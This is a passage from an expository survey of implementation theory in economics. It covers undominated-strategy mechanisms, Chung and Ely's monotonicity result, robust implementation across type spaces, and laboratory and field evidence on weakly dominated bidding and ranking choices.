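A second-price auction with a reserve still gives the best revenue guarantee under conditions like those for private values, but applied to the bidders' lowest possible values. This auction has no dominant-strategy equilibrium and, in general, no truthful ex post equilibrium. So even a principal who wants a guarantee against every undominated bid should not always restrict herself to mechanisms that have one of these equilibria.

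### No revelation principle

Yamashita's upper limit is useful because there is no general way to simplify the search for mechanisms. The revelation principle works for dominant strategies and Bayesian Nash equilibrium because a best message stays best when the principal removes messages that other players never send. But weak dominance can depend on those unused messages. If one message does better than another except when an opponent sends a particular message, where the second does better, both can be undominated. Removing the opponent's message then leaves the second one dominated. Removing a message can also make an unwanted message undominated, if the removed message was the only one that dominated it.

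When two agents have two types each, a direct mechanism gives each agent two messages. Carroll shows that for any number M, there is a set-valued rule in this setting that a finite mechanism can implement in undominated strategies, but only if each agent has at least M messages.

In Carroll's construction, each agent has 2M messages arranged in a circle, and every pair of messages gives a different outcome. One type of agent 1 prefers each even-numbered message to the odd-numbered one before it, whatever agent 2 sends, so that type uses only even numbers. The other type prefers each odd-numbered message to the even-numbered one before it, with 2M coming before 1, so it uses only odd numbers. The same holds for agent 2. For each pair of types, the outcomes acceptable under the rule are exactly those that the messages used by these types can produce.

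Shorter circles fail because of how Carroll chooses the preferences. For any fixed message from agent 2, agent 1's two types rank the resulting outcomes in the same order, except for the position of one outcome. A circle must include that outcome, because if both types agreed on the order, the messages couldn't each be better than the one before all the way round. Which of agent 1's messages is needed depends on agent 2's message, and vice versa. With six messages each, keeping agent 1's message 2 requires keeping agent 2's message 4, which requires agent 1's message 4, then agent 2's message 2, agent 1's message 6, and finally agent 2's message 6.

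The result rules out a shortcut that works in every setting, but it does not rule out progress in particular ones, such as Yamashita's auctions. Carroll also proves that the difficulty arises only when at least two agents have private information. If only one agent has more than one type, one message per type is enough. For a fixed number of agents and acceptable outcomes, the number of messages a principal could need is bounded.

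### Lotteries and strict dominance

In 1995, Börgers studied the related question of which rules a mechanism can implement if agents are assumed only to avoid strictly dominated strategies. Under mild conditions, the only single-valued rules that a finite mechanism without lotteries can implement are dictatorial, even if agents delete strictly dominated strategies repeatedly. Börgers left open whether lotteries would allow non-dictatorial rules.

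*Börgers's Open Question Resolved* (Xiong, September 2025) answers the question by showing that lotteries don't help with a single round of deletion. A message that gives an agent her favourite outcome for certain in some case is never strictly dominated for her, because no other message can do better in that case. The principal therefore can't exclude enough messages to choose anything else, unless the rule follows a dictator. Weak dominance can exclude such a message if another does equally well in that case and better elsewhere, as happens with false favourites in the game with whole numbers.

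With repeated deletion, the answer depends on the number of outcomes. If there are only two, dictatorship is still the only possibility. With three or more, Xiong constructs a finite mechanism with lotteries that implements a non-dictatorial rule. The mechanism needs neither money nor endless chains of messages. Most earlier positive results for finite mechanisms relied on strong assumptions about preferences, such as being able to punish one agent without affecting the others.

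## When agents' information differs slightly from what the principal assumed

Finite mechanisms avoid endless chains of messages, but they don't protect the principal from small mistakes about what the agents know. In Chung and Ely's example, player 1 either imposes option a or lets player 2 choose between b and c. The slightest doubt about the state of the world makes a weakly dominated message undominated and can bring back an equilibrium that the principal doesn't want.

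There are two possible states, B and C. Player 1 ranks the options c, a, b from best to worst in both states. Player 2 ranks them a, b, c in state B and a, c, b in state C. The principal wants a in state B and c in state C. The players send their messages simultaneously.

| | Player 2 names b | Player 2 names c |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 imposes a | a | a |
| Player 1 lets player 2 choose | b | c |

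Suppose both players know the state. In state B, the only Nash equilibrium is for player 1 to impose a and player 2 to name b. The same messages are an equilibrium in state C, because player 1 would get b, his worst option, if he let player 2 choose, and her answer makes no difference while he imposes a. But state C has a second equilibrium, in which he lets her choose and she names c. Naming b is weakly dominated for her in state C, so excluding weakly dominated strategies leaves only the second equilibrium, which gives the outcome the principal wants.

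Suppose that player 1 still knows the state, but player 2 sometimes mistakes B for C. If the states are equally likely and she makes this mistake one time in a thousand, she is about 99.9 per cent sure of C whenever she observes it. Naming b is no longer dominated, because player 1 might let her choose only in state B. There is therefore an undominated Bayesian equilibrium in which player 1 always imposes a and player 2 always names b, so a wins in state C. This remains true if she makes the mistake one time in a billion.

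The equilibrium that the principal wants still exists, but a little doubt brings back a bad one that she can't rule out. In the electronic mail game, a little doubt instead destroys a good equilibrium. Chung and Ely (*Econometrica*, 2003) argue that a principal who worries about even the slightest uncertainty should guard against the bad equilibrium's return. They require a mechanism to give the right outcome in every undominated equilibrium when there is no doubt, and in every limit of undominated equilibria as the doubt vanishes.

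### Maskin monotonicity

This requirement undoes much of what excluding weakly dominated strategies achieves when agents know one another's preferences. Chung and Ely prove that if preferences are strict, only Maskin-monotonic rules can meet it, whatever mechanism the principal uses. Write f(θ) for the outcome that the rule f selects in state θ. The rule is Maskin-monotonic if, for any two states θ and θ′ with f(θ) ≠ f(θ′), there are an agent i and an outcome y such that

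uᵢ(f(θ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(y, θ) and uᵢ(y, θ′) > uᵢ(f(θ), θ′).

If the rule stops selecting an outcome when the state changes from θ to θ′, some agent must have come to prefer another outcome, y, to it. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) calls this agent a "whistle-blower". She gains by asking for y if everyone behaves as though the state were θ when it is really θ′, but has no reason to ask for it when the state really is θ.

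The rule in the example is not monotonic. Between states B and C, player 1's ranking stays the same, and player 2 only swaps b and c, both of which she ranks below a. No outcome rises above a in either player's ranking, so a monotonic rule that selects a in state B must also select it in state C.

Monotonicity is necessary for full implementation in ordinary Nash equilibrium. Novikov (2026) recounts in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* that Maskin also proved it is sufficient when there are at least three agents and the rule satisfies no veto power. Danilov later found a stronger form of monotonicity that is necessary and sufficient for three or more agents.

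The proof of Chung and Ely's theorem generalises their example. Suppose a mechanism meets their requirement and no agent comes to prefer any outcome to f(θ) when the state changes from θ to θ′. The proof shows that f(θ′) must then equal f(θ).

1. In state θ, some undominated Nash equilibrium m* gives f(θ). It is also a Nash equilibrium in θ′, because any deviation that was profitable in θ′ would have been profitable in θ too.
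2. If no message in m* is weakly dominated in θ′, the mechanism can produce f(θ) in θ′, so the two outcomes must be the same.
3. Otherwise, some agent's message mᵢ* is dominated in θ′. It was undominated in θ, so for each message that dominates it in θ′, the others have some messages against which mᵢ* is strictly better in θ. Strict preferences matter here. Without them, the two messages might have been equally good in θ in every case.
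4. Now add a tiny probability that this agent mistakes θ for θ′ while the others observe θ correctly. The others might send the messages from step 3 when they observe θ, and their part of m* when they observe θ′. Against those strategies, mᵢ* is strictly better if the state is θ and at least as good if it is θ′, so nothing dominates it.
5. Everyone sending m* in both states is therefore an undominated equilibrium, however small the probability of a mistake. It gives f(θ) in state θ′, so f(θ′) must equal f(θ).

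Preferences don't have to be strict, as long as an agent who is indifferent between two outcomes in one state is indifferent between them in every state. A resident who cares about a bridge and her own taxes, but never about her neighbours' taxes, meets this condition.

If voters may have any strict ranking of three or more options, the theorem rules out plurality voting with a fixed tie-breaking rule, which was possible under undominated Nash equilibrium.

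More rules can be implemented when preferences are more restricted. Chung and Ely prove that slightly stronger versions of monotonicity and no veto power are enough if there are at least three agents and the rule never selects an outcome that is worst for any of them. In their mechanism, the principal chooses f(θ) if everyone reports θ. If one agent reports θ′ instead, she gets an outcome that is worse for her than f(θ) in state θ but better in state θ′, if there is one. Each agent strictly prefers to tell the truth when the others do, so a small enough doubt doesn't change her choice.

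The mechanism settles some other disagreements by granting the request of whoever names the highest whole number, the kind of device Jackson criticised. It differs from Maskin's original mechanism, in which small doubts can lead to outcomes that no Nash equilibrium would give, as Kunimoto (2006) showed in *On The Non-Robustness Of Nash Implementation*.

### Contracts about facts that no court can check

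Chung and Ely apply their theorem to an employer who wants to reward a worker for effort that raises the firm's future profits. Both can observe how profitable the firm will be, but a court can't verify it, so the contract can make pay depend only on messages the two send.

The employer's preferences over payments depend on the firm's profits, unlike the worker's, because she tolerates more risk when she is richer. With logarithmic utility, for example, she would accept an equal chance of winning 12 or losing 10 if her wealth were 100, because 112 × 90 is more than 100². But she would refuse it if her wealth were 50, because 62 × 40 is less than 50².

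If both are certain about future profits, this difference is enough to implement the best contract in undominated Nash equilibrium, provided the contract can punish one party without affecting the other. But the worker knows how hard he worked, so the employer may suspect that he knows slightly more about future profits than she does. The contract then has to be Maskin-monotonic. It isn't, because if she prefers a gamble to paying the bonus when profits are low, she also prefers it when profits are high, so no test can expose a false report of high profits. The worker's pay must therefore be the same whether profits are high or low, which gives him no reason to work hard.

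In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) find a similar problem when the parties move in turn. In their example, a buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10, and the principal wants the buyer to pay its true value. The buyer announces a value and pays that amount, unless he announces 10 and the seller challenges him. If challenged, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may buy the good for 6. If he buys it, the seller receives both the fine and the price. If he refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

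After a challenge, a buyer who knows the good is worth 14 accepts, because 14 − 6 = 8 is more than 14/2 = 7. A buyer who knows it is worth 10 refuses, because 10 − 6 = 4 is less than 10/2 = 5. The seller therefore gains from challenging a lie and loses from challenging the truth. A buyer who lies ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1 instead of 0, so he tells the truth.

Now suppose the buyer and seller each have a slightly unreliable signal of the value, and the buyer's is much more accurate. If the buyer were always truthful, a seller who heard "10" would trust his announcement over her own signal and not challenge it. A buyer whose signal indicated 14 could then say 10 and save 4. Truth-telling is therefore no longer an equilibrium in pure strategies, however small the errors. Aghion and colleagues also prove that whenever a finite sequential mechanism implements a rule that isn't Maskin-monotonic,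 arbitrarily small doubts about the state can create an unwanted perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

### Agents who know their own preferences

Chung and Ely's theorem depends on agents who are unsure of their own preferences and think that others may know more. Under private values, a weakly dominated message stays dominated however uncertain the agents become about one another. Chung and Ely caution that small doubts can still create new equilibria in some badly behaved mechanisms, even without dominated messages.

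In the earlier sale of a painting, a false answer from the buyer is weakly dominated if the painting's worth depends only on how much she likes it. But suppose it is worth 10 if genuine and 4 if it is a copy. The buyer is 99.9 per cent sure that it is genuine, and the seller knows whether it is. The seller might ask for a test only when the painting is a copy. Against that strategy, the buyer does better to say 4, because saying 10 would commit her to paying 7. Saying 4 is therefore undominated, and there is an undominated equilibrium in which both always say 4 and a genuine painting sells for 3 instead of 8.

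Private values are a reasonable assumption for votes about tastes, auctions of goods for personal use, and many decisions about sharing the cost of a public project. The assumption is poor for oil leases, purchases from a better-informed seller, and contracts that depend on future profits.

Undominated strategies can still be useful when agents know their own values only approximately. *Knightian Auctions* shows that no dominant-strategy mechanism can then guarantee much more welfare than giving the item to a random bidder, but that the principal can guarantee more if she relies on bidders to choose undominated strategies.

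What counts as a slight doubt also matters. When player 2 mistakes B for C in the first example, player 1 is certain of B and she is almost certain of C, so they are far from having common knowledge of the state. Such mistakes are very rare, but the unwanted equilibrium depends on them. If the players' combined information strongly indicated C whenever she observed C, c would probably be the better choice whenever player 1 let her choose, and naming b would stay dominated.

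In *How robust is undominated Nash implementation?*, Kunimoto (2010) shows that this distinction matters in general. The principal can meet Chung and Ely's requirement for almost any rule if she is certain that the agents have approximate common knowledge, but only for monotonic rules if she is only nearly certain. The second case seems more realistic, since a principal can hardly be certain what her agents know about each other's knowledge.

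### Every possible set of beliefs

Agents who know their own preferences may still have beliefs about others that the principal did not expect. In the bridge example, a resident who values the bridge and expects her neighbours to be truthful will admit to valuing it only if she thinks each neighbour values it with probability at most 2/3. If a survey led her to put that probability at 0.8, she would lie.

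In *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, Bergemann and Morris (2009) look for mechanisms that work whatever agents believe. They separate an agent's payoff type, which is her private information about preferences, from her beliefs. A type space lists each agent's possible types, each with a payoff type and a belief about the others' types. These beliefs don't have to come from a common prior. A rule is robustly implementable if a single mechanism gives the outcome the rule prescribes in every Bayesian Nash equilibrium on every type space.

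*Robust implementation in general mechanisms* (Bergemann and Morris, 2011) shows that a robustly implementable social choice function must satisfy Bayesian monotonicity on every type space, a strictly stronger condition than Maskin monotonicity.

In a finite mechanism, the messages that agents might send in some equilibrium on some type space are those that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated messages. This avoids having to check every type space directly, which would be infeasible. Yamashita (2014), in *Strategic and structural uncertainties in robust implementation*, proves that one round of deletion is enough under private values. Some finite mechanism gives acceptable outcomes in every equilibrium on every type space if and only if some finite mechanism gives acceptable outcomes whenever agents avoid strictly dominated messages. The result also covers set-valued rules.

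No type sends a strictly dominated message in equilibrium, whatever she believes. So if every combination of messages that are not strictly dominated gives an acceptable outcome, every equilibrium does too.

For the converse, suppose a mechanism works on every type space. After strictly dominated messages are repeatedly deleted, each message that remains for a payoff type is a best response to some belief about the others' payoff types and remaining messages. Yamashita constructs a type space with a type for every pair of a payoff type and one of its remaining messages, and gives that type the belief that justifies the message. Every type sending its own message is then an equilibrium. All combinations of remaining messages occur in this equilibrium, so all of them must give acceptable outcomes.

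The principal can now remove every message that has been deleted for all types. Under private values, if a message was deleted for one type but remains for another, the first type has a remaining message, or a lottery over remaining messages, that is strictly better against everything the other agents can still send, regardless of which of their types sends it. One round of deletion in the smaller mechanism therefore replaces all the earlier rounds.

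A principal who assumes nothing about agents' beliefs gains nothing by assuming that they play an equilibrium, but this applies only to finite mechanisms. Kunimoto and Saran (2020), in *Robust Implementation in Rationalizable Strategies in General Mechanisms*, point out that an infinite mechanism may have no equilibrium on some type spaces even when agents have rationalizable messages.

### Strict dominance and majority rule

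Yamashita's theorem is about strict dominance, which matters for the three-voter ballot because an untruthful vote there is only weakly dominated. Everyone always voting b is also an equilibrium on every type space. The ballot therefore implements majority rule if voters avoid weakly dominated strategies, but not if they merely play a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

No other finite mechanism can solve this problem on every type space. If one could, then by Yamashita's theorem some finite mechanism would give the majority's choice whenever voters avoided strictly dominated messages. Let m be a message that is not strictly dominated for voter 1 when she prefers b. If the other two voters prefer a, then a wins for certain when she sends m. She can't do better than that when she prefers a, so m is not strictly dominated for her then either. Now suppose that voter 2 prefers a and voter 3 prefers b.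 The majority's choice is then whichever option voter 1 prefers. But she can send m in either case, and the other voters' messages can stay the same, so the mechanism can't always be right.

A principal who accepts a small chance of error can avoid this difficulty by following one randomly drawn ballot with probability 0.01, as before. Whatever the voters believe, the wrong option then wins at most one time in 300.

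Yamashita generalises this to settings with private values where the principal can use lotteries and accepts any lottery over acceptable outcomes. There must also be a direct mechanism, like the random ballot, in which every report except the truth is strictly dominated. Under these conditions, if a rule has at least one good equilibrium on every type space, the principal can implement it approximately, assuming only that agents avoid strictly dominated messages. In the vote, the only advantage of relying on caution instead of a lottery is that she avoids that small chance of error.

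### When one round of deletion is not enough

An example by Yamashita shows that the equivalence fails when values are interdependent. Agents 1 and 2 have payoff types θ₁ and θ₂, each of which is 1 or −1. If the outcome is the number x, agent 1 gets xθ₁ and agent 2 gets xθ₁θ₂. The principal wants the following outcomes.

| | θ₂ = 1 | θ₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ = 1 | 3 | 1 |
| θ₁ = −1 | −3 | −1 |

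In the direct mechanism, agent 1's report determines whether the outcome is positive or negative, so telling the truth is strictly better for him whatever agent 2 reports. Once his lies are deleted, telling the truth is strictly better for agent 2 as well. She gets 3 from the truth and 1 from a lie if θ₂ is 1, and −1 from the truth and −3 from a lie if θ₂ is −1. Two rounds of deletion leave only truth-telling, so the direct mechanism works on every type space.

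But no mechanism can implement this rule in a single round. Agent 2's payoff stays the same if θ₁ and θ₂ both change sign, so any message that is a best response for one of her types is also a best response for the other type when that type has the opposite belief about θ₁. The two types have the same strictly dominated messages, so the principal can't tell them apart.

The equivalence holds again if agents can't infer from each other's behaviour any of the information that matters to them. For example, a company may bid aggressively for an oil lease because it thinks there is a lot of oil, which matters to its rivals, or because its own drilling costs are low, which doesn't. Yamashita proves that one round is enough if private circumstances such as drilling costs vary so much that a company with any estimate of the oil could have made any bid.

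Even repeated deletion fails when agents' preferences depend too much on one another's types. Bergemann and Morris consider n agents who each value a public good at their own type plus γ times the sum of the others' types. An efficient direct mechanism with suitable payments has a truthful ex post equilibrium for any γ ≥ 0. But as in the generalized Vickrey auction, repeated deletion works only if an agent's own type affects her value more than all the others' types combined, because each round multiplies the largest possible misreport by γ(n − 1). With three agents and γ = 0.25, the largest misreport halves each round, but with γ = 0.6 no report is ever deleted. Bergemann and Morris prove that if γ(n − 1) is 1 or more, no other mechanism can robustly implement the efficient rule.

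A principal may need outcomes to stay close to the desired ones only when agents' types are close to those in her model, not under every conceivable belief. Chen, Kunimoto and Sun (2023) study this requirement in *Continuous implementation with payoff knowledge*. They show that if agents' types are correlated in a way that almost all priors satisfy, she can meet it for any incentive-compatible rule with arbitrarily small payments, even when values are interdependent. Agents must still know how payoffs depend on everyone's payoff types. Oury and Tercieux (2012) showed that without this assumption, even local robustness substantially restricts the rules she can use.

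## Do people avoid weakly dominated strategies?

Economists have most often used second-price auctions to test whether people avoid weakly dominated strategies. The experimenter tells each participant what the item is worth to them and pays the winner that value minus the price. Every bid other than the assigned value is weakly dominated, so mistakes are easy to identify.

### Bidding above value

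*Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Levin, Kagel and Harstad, 1987) compared second-price auctions with English auctions, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. Prices in English auctions soon settled near the level that theory predicts, but prices in second-price auctions stayed an average of 11 per cent above it.

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, looked at individual bids. The participants, business and economics students at the University of Houston, started with $10 and drew a new value between $0 and $28.30 for each auction.

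| Bid in second-price auctions | Five bidders | Ten bidders |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 cents above value | 67.2% | 57.9% |
| Within 5 cents of value | 27.0% | 32.5% |
| More than 5 cents below value | 5.7% | 9.6% |

People who overbid added about a dollar, whatever their value was. They did take the auction's rules into account. In first-price auctions, where bidding one's value can never earn a profit, about 90 per cent of bids were below value. In third-price auctions, where theory predicts bids above value, more than 80 per cent of bids were above it.

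Experience helped little. Only 2 of 21 participants ended a series by bidding exactly their value five or more times in a row, and losing money didn't lead people to bid truthfully. The auctions did become more efficient over time, apparently because people began to overbid by more similar amounts, which makes the bidder with the highest value more likely to win.

Kagel and Levin think that participants don't naturally ask what a winning bid above their value gains them that a bid equal to their value wouldn't. Auction results seldom prompt them to ask, because with five bidders the winner lost money 25 per cent of the time, so the average bidder lost money in only 5 per cent of auctions.

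The mistake also costs little. Suppose a bidder bids a dollar more than her value while four rivals bid truthfully. The extra dollar changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid falls between her value and her bid, which happens in about 3.5 per cent of auctions. In those auctions she loses 50 cents on average, so her expected loss is less than 2 cents per auction, compared with an expected profit of 94 cents from truthful bidding.

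Georganas, Levin and McGee (2016), in *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, propose that bidders understand that a higher bid can help or hurt them, but overestimate how much it improves their chances of winning or underestimate what it might cost. Such optimism can't be the whole explanation, because it might also be expected to make sellers competing in procurement auctions ask for less than their costs, and they don't.

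Experience with English auctions does seem to help. Ronald Harstad's *Dominant Strategy Adoption, Efficiency, and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules* (2000) found that overbidding persisted among people who had already bid in second-price auctions, but that people who had first bid in an English auction came closer to bidding their values. The teaching site EconPort points out that anyone who wins an English auction at a price above their value always loses money.

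These experiments show that many people use weakly dominated strategies, but not why, because bidders can make the same bid for different reasons. A bidder may be sure that no rival will bid just above her value, in which case she is maximising her expected utility, although she isn't being cautious. Or she may never have worked out what would happen if a rival did bid just above her value.

### Obvious dominance

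Comparing the two auction formats helps separate these explanations, because choosing when to quit an English auction is strategically much like choosing a sealed bid. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2015) attributes the difference to how easily a person can recognise the best strategy. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at the first point where it differs from any alternative, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the alternative's best. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every agent has an obviously dominant strategy.

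Suppose a bidder values an item at $10. If the price in an English auction is $8, she gets nothing by quitting and can't lose money by staying until $10. If the price is $11, she can't profit by staying, so quitting is obviously right. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, a bid of $11 might win the item for $3, while a bid of $10 might lose. To see that $10 is better, she has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid. Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly the ones a person can recognise as weakly dominant without such case-by-case reasoning.

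People often find such reasoning difficult. Li cites an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky on the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is better whatever the other player does. When participants knew the other player had defected, 97 per cent defected, and when they knew the other had cooperated, 84 per cent did. When they didn't know, only 63 per cent defected.

An honest vote in the three-voter ballot is not obviously dominant under Li's definition, because a voter who prefers a could vote for a and see b win, or vote for b and see a win. To recognize that an honest vote is weakly dominant, she has to notice that her vote matters only when the other two split.

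Li tested the theory with 144 participants at Ohio State University, in groups of four. Each group played ten rounds of either a sealed-bid second-price auction or an English auction with a rising price clock. They then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar version in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount up to $3.

Finally, the groups divided four cash prizes in order of priority. In the sealed version, participants submitted rankings, and a computer gave each person their highest-ranked remaining prize. In the obviously strategy-proof version, they took turns picking a prize. The table shows the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, and how often the prizes went to the wrong people.

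| Game and rounds | Sealed version | Obviously strategy-proof version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prizes, rounds 1–5 | 43.3% wrong | 7.8% wrong |
| Prizes, rounds 6–10 | 28.9% wrong | 6.7% wrong |

The errors in the standard sealed-bid auction were large compared with the profit a truthful winner could expect, which was only about $4. The errors in the prize game are even more striking. Participants knew what every prize was worth and only had to list four amounts of money from highest to lowest, yet 29 per cent of the lists were wrong. The most common mistake, swapping the two best prizes, accounted for only 38 of the 209 incorrect lists.

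A lack of caution could explain some of these lists, since a person who is sure the best prize will be gone loses nothing by ranking it second. But people made far fewer errors when they picked prizes in turn, which suggests many had trouble seeing which ranking was best.

Obvious dominance itself may not explain the improvement. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated the auction comparison in *Obviousness around the clock* (2022) and added intermediate formats. In one, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock rise. In another, they bid on the clock but couldn't see when others quit. Bids moved significantly closer to values when people watched the clock after bidding, and again when they could see others quit. Letting them bid on the clock, which makes truthful bidding obviously dominant, had no significant effect.

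### Secure implementation

Another possible reason for untruthful play is that strategy-proof mechanisms often have other equilibria. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, look for mechanisms with no bad equilibria. A mechanism securely implements a rule if, whatever the agents' preferences, it has a dominant-strategy equilibrium with the outcome the rule prescribes, and every Nash equilibrium gives that outcome. The principal then doesn't have to assume that agents avoid weakly dominated strategies, because any equilibrium they settle into gives the right outcome. Agents who can't predict what others will do still have a dominant strategy.

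Saijo and colleagues prove that a rule f can be securely implemented if and only if it is strategy-proof and has the "rectangular property". Let u be the agents' true preferences and ũ any other profile of preferences they might report. The property requires that if

uᵢ(f(ũᵢ, ũ₋ᵢ)) = uᵢ(f(uᵢ, ũ₋ᵢ)) for every agent i,

then f(ũ) = f(u). In words, if nobody would gain or lose by being the only one to tell the truth, the false reports must give the same outcome as the true ones.

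To see why this is enough, suppose the reports ũ are a Nash equilibrium of the direct mechanism. No agent would gain by switching to the truth, because ũ is an equilibrium, and no agent would lose, because the rule is strategy-proof. Each agent is therefore indifferent between their report and the truth, so the rectangular property guarantees that ũ gives the same outcome as truthful reports.

Majority rule is not securely implementable. If three voters all prefer a but all vote for b, none of them can change the result by voting honestly alone, so b wins in equilibrium. The second-price auction is not securely implementable either. Saijo and colleagues show that when each voter has a favourite point on a scale and the principal can't use money, any securely implementable rule is either dictatorial or inefficient. Secure implementation is more promising when agents can make payments and choose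 the amount of a public good from a continuum.

Timothy Cason joined the three of them to test whether secure mechanisms work better in practice. An early version of the paper, *Secure Implementation Experiments* by Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom (2003), reported clear differences in how often people chose dominant strategies. The team published the experiment in 2006, and *セキュア遂行*, a Japanese article by Saijo and Yamato (西條 and 大和, 2007), describes it in detail. The 80 participants, half at Tokyo Metropolitan University and half at Purdue University, played eight or ten rounds with a new partner each time. They saw only a table of their own payoffs, not the rules behind it.

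Half of the participants played the pivotal mechanism, a version of VCG. Player 1 loses 6 if a project goes ahead, and player 2 gains 8. Each player reports a value, and the project goes ahead if the two reports add up to at least 0. A player whose report changes the decision pays the other player's resulting loss, as calculated from the other player's report. If both report truthfully, the project goes ahead, player 1 loses 6, and player 2 pays 6 and keeps 2.

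This game has many equilibria with the wrong decision. In one, player 1 reports −15 and player 2 reports 0, so the project doesn't go ahead and nobody pays. Player 2 could reverse the decision only by paying 15 for a project worth 8. The players' payoffs add up to 0, compared with −4 if they tell the truth.

The other half played a secure mechanism that sets the level of a public good. Player 1's ideal level is 12 and player 2's is 17. The mechanism chooses the average of the two reported ideals, r₁ and r₂, and charges payments that give player 1

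−½[(r₁ − 12)² + (r₂ − 12)²].

Player 1 does best by reporting 12 whatever player 2 reports, and misreporting by 4 lowers player 1's payoff by 8. The experimenters rounded the payoffs, so a report one unit away from the truth sometimes did equally well, but the game still had only one equilibrium.

| Result for 180 pairs in each treatment | Pivotal mechanism | Secure mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Both players chose a dominant strategy | 90 | 146 |
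| Another equilibrium with the right decision | 60 | 0 |
| Another equilibrium with the wrong decision | 1 | 0 |
| Not an equilibrium | 29 | 34 |

In the pivotal mechanism, 90 pairs included at least one weakly dominated choice. In 61 of them, neither player could have earned more by switching, given what the other did. In the other 29, at least one player made a mistake that cost them money. The project did not go ahead in any of those 29 pairs, or in the one bad equilibrium.

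*Double Implementation in Dominant Strategy Equilibria and Ex Post Equilibria* (Hagiwara, 2019) suggests an explanation for the many Nash equilibria with the right decision. If one player finds a dominant strategy, the other only has to find a best response to it to reach such an equilibrium. This is easier than finding a strategy that is best against every strategy the opponent might play.

The experiment doesn't show that the secure mechanism worked because it has a single equilibrium. In that mechanism, every report more than one unit from the truth is strictly dominated, so such a report always lowers the participant's payoff, whereas a false report in the pivotal mechanism often leaves it unchanged. Participants may have been responding to this stronger incentive to report truthfully. Hagiwara also notes that the theory assumes agents know one another's preferences, but the participants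 knew only their own. Hagiwara therefore studies a weaker requirement, that every ex post equilibrium should give the right outcome. Majority rule fails this requirement too, because everyone always voting b is an ex post equilibrium.

How the experimenter presents the game makes a large difference. In earlier tests of the pivotal mechanism, fewer than 20 per cent of reports were truthful when participants saw only the rules, compared with nearly half when they also saw a payoff table. Truthful reporting rose to 64 per cent in a simpler version, where participants had three possible reports and faced a computer that chose at random. The computer used every strategy regularly, so a participant who understood this had no reason to ignore any of them. More than a third of the reports were still false, which suggests that caution alone isn't enough if people can't easily see which strategy is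 dominated.

### Ranking hospitals and universities

Laboratory stakes are small, and people might take more care over their careers. Many countries use the deferred acceptance algorithm to assign graduates to hospitals or students to universities. Each applicant submits a ranking and is provisionally matched with the highest-ranked place that will take them, which they keep unless a stronger applicant displaces them. When applicants may rank as many places as they like, ranking them honestly is a dominant strategy.

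Some applicants in matching markets choose weakly dominated strategies even when the stakes are high and they get expert advice. Li cites evidence from Alex Rees-Jones and from Avinatan Hassidim and colleagues. Rees-Jones surveyed American medical students about the rankings they submitted for hospital training posts, and some had misstated their preferences to try to improve their chances. Hassidim and colleagues studied applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel, who could rank the same programme with and without a scholarship. The scholarship came with no conditions, but applicants often ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one.

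Many such mistakes make no difference. Georgy Artemov, Yeon-Koo Che and Yinghua He studied university applications in the Australian state of Victoria, where some courses offer both full-fee and subsidised places. Some applicants listed the full-fee place but not the subsidised place on the same course. This choice is dominated, but it usually didn't affect the result, because an applicant whose marks are far below the cut-off for a subsidised place loses nothing by leaving it out.

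Even a harmless omission violates the premise that people are cautious, because a cautious applicant would list the subsidised place in case the cut-off fell. Most of these omissions hardly matter to a principal who cares only about who gets which place. Brown and colleagues' 2026 experiment with beginners and experts is less reassuring. A weakly dominated claim cost a beginner only a few cents in expectation, but it left the principal unable to tell beginners from experts.

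Researchers can identify only obvious mistakes from admissions data, such as turning down free money. If an applicant ranks a less competitive hospital above a famous one, they can't tell from the ranking whether she misstated her preferences or prefers the less famous one. They can ask her in a survey, but her answer depends on her memory and honesty.

### Why experience may not remove the errors

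People can learn to avoid a mistake only if it sometimes lowers their payoff. A weakly dominated strategy does worse than the strategy that dominates it only when other players behave in certain ways, and they may stop behaving in those ways before people have learned to avoid the dominated strategy.

In one evolutionary model, members of two large populations meet at random and gradually copy more successful behaviour. A player from the first population chooses T or B, and a player from the second chooses L or R. The first player's payoff is listed first.

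| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

B is weakly dominated, because it is worse than T only against R. R is strictly dominated. Let x be the share of the first population that plays B and y the share of the second that plays R. Under the replicator dynamics, a standard model of imitation, the ratio between the shares of two actions grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs. This gives

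d/dt ln(x/(1 − x)) = −y and d/dt ln(y/(1 − y)) = −1.

If half of the second population starts with R, the share playing R is y = 1/(1 + eᵗ), which soon becomes small. B declines only while R is common, and the total pressure against B over all time is ∫ y dt = ln 2, so the odds of B fall by exactly half. If half of the first population starts with B, a third of it still plays B in the end.

Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang showed in 1992 that a broad class of evolutionary dynamics eliminates strictly dominated strategies but may leave weakly dominated ones in use.

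Occasional mistakes don't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a small fraction δ of each population switches to a random action in each unit of time. R then never disappears, but its share is only about δ/2, so the pressure against B is about as weak as the random switching that keeps bringing B back. The two forces balance when

½x(1 − x) = ½ − x,

which gives x ≈ 0.38. B's share stays near 38 per cent however small δ is. Trembling-hand perfection excludes B because its players respond fully to even the smallest risk, whereas people who learn from experience respond more slowly when the risk is smaller.

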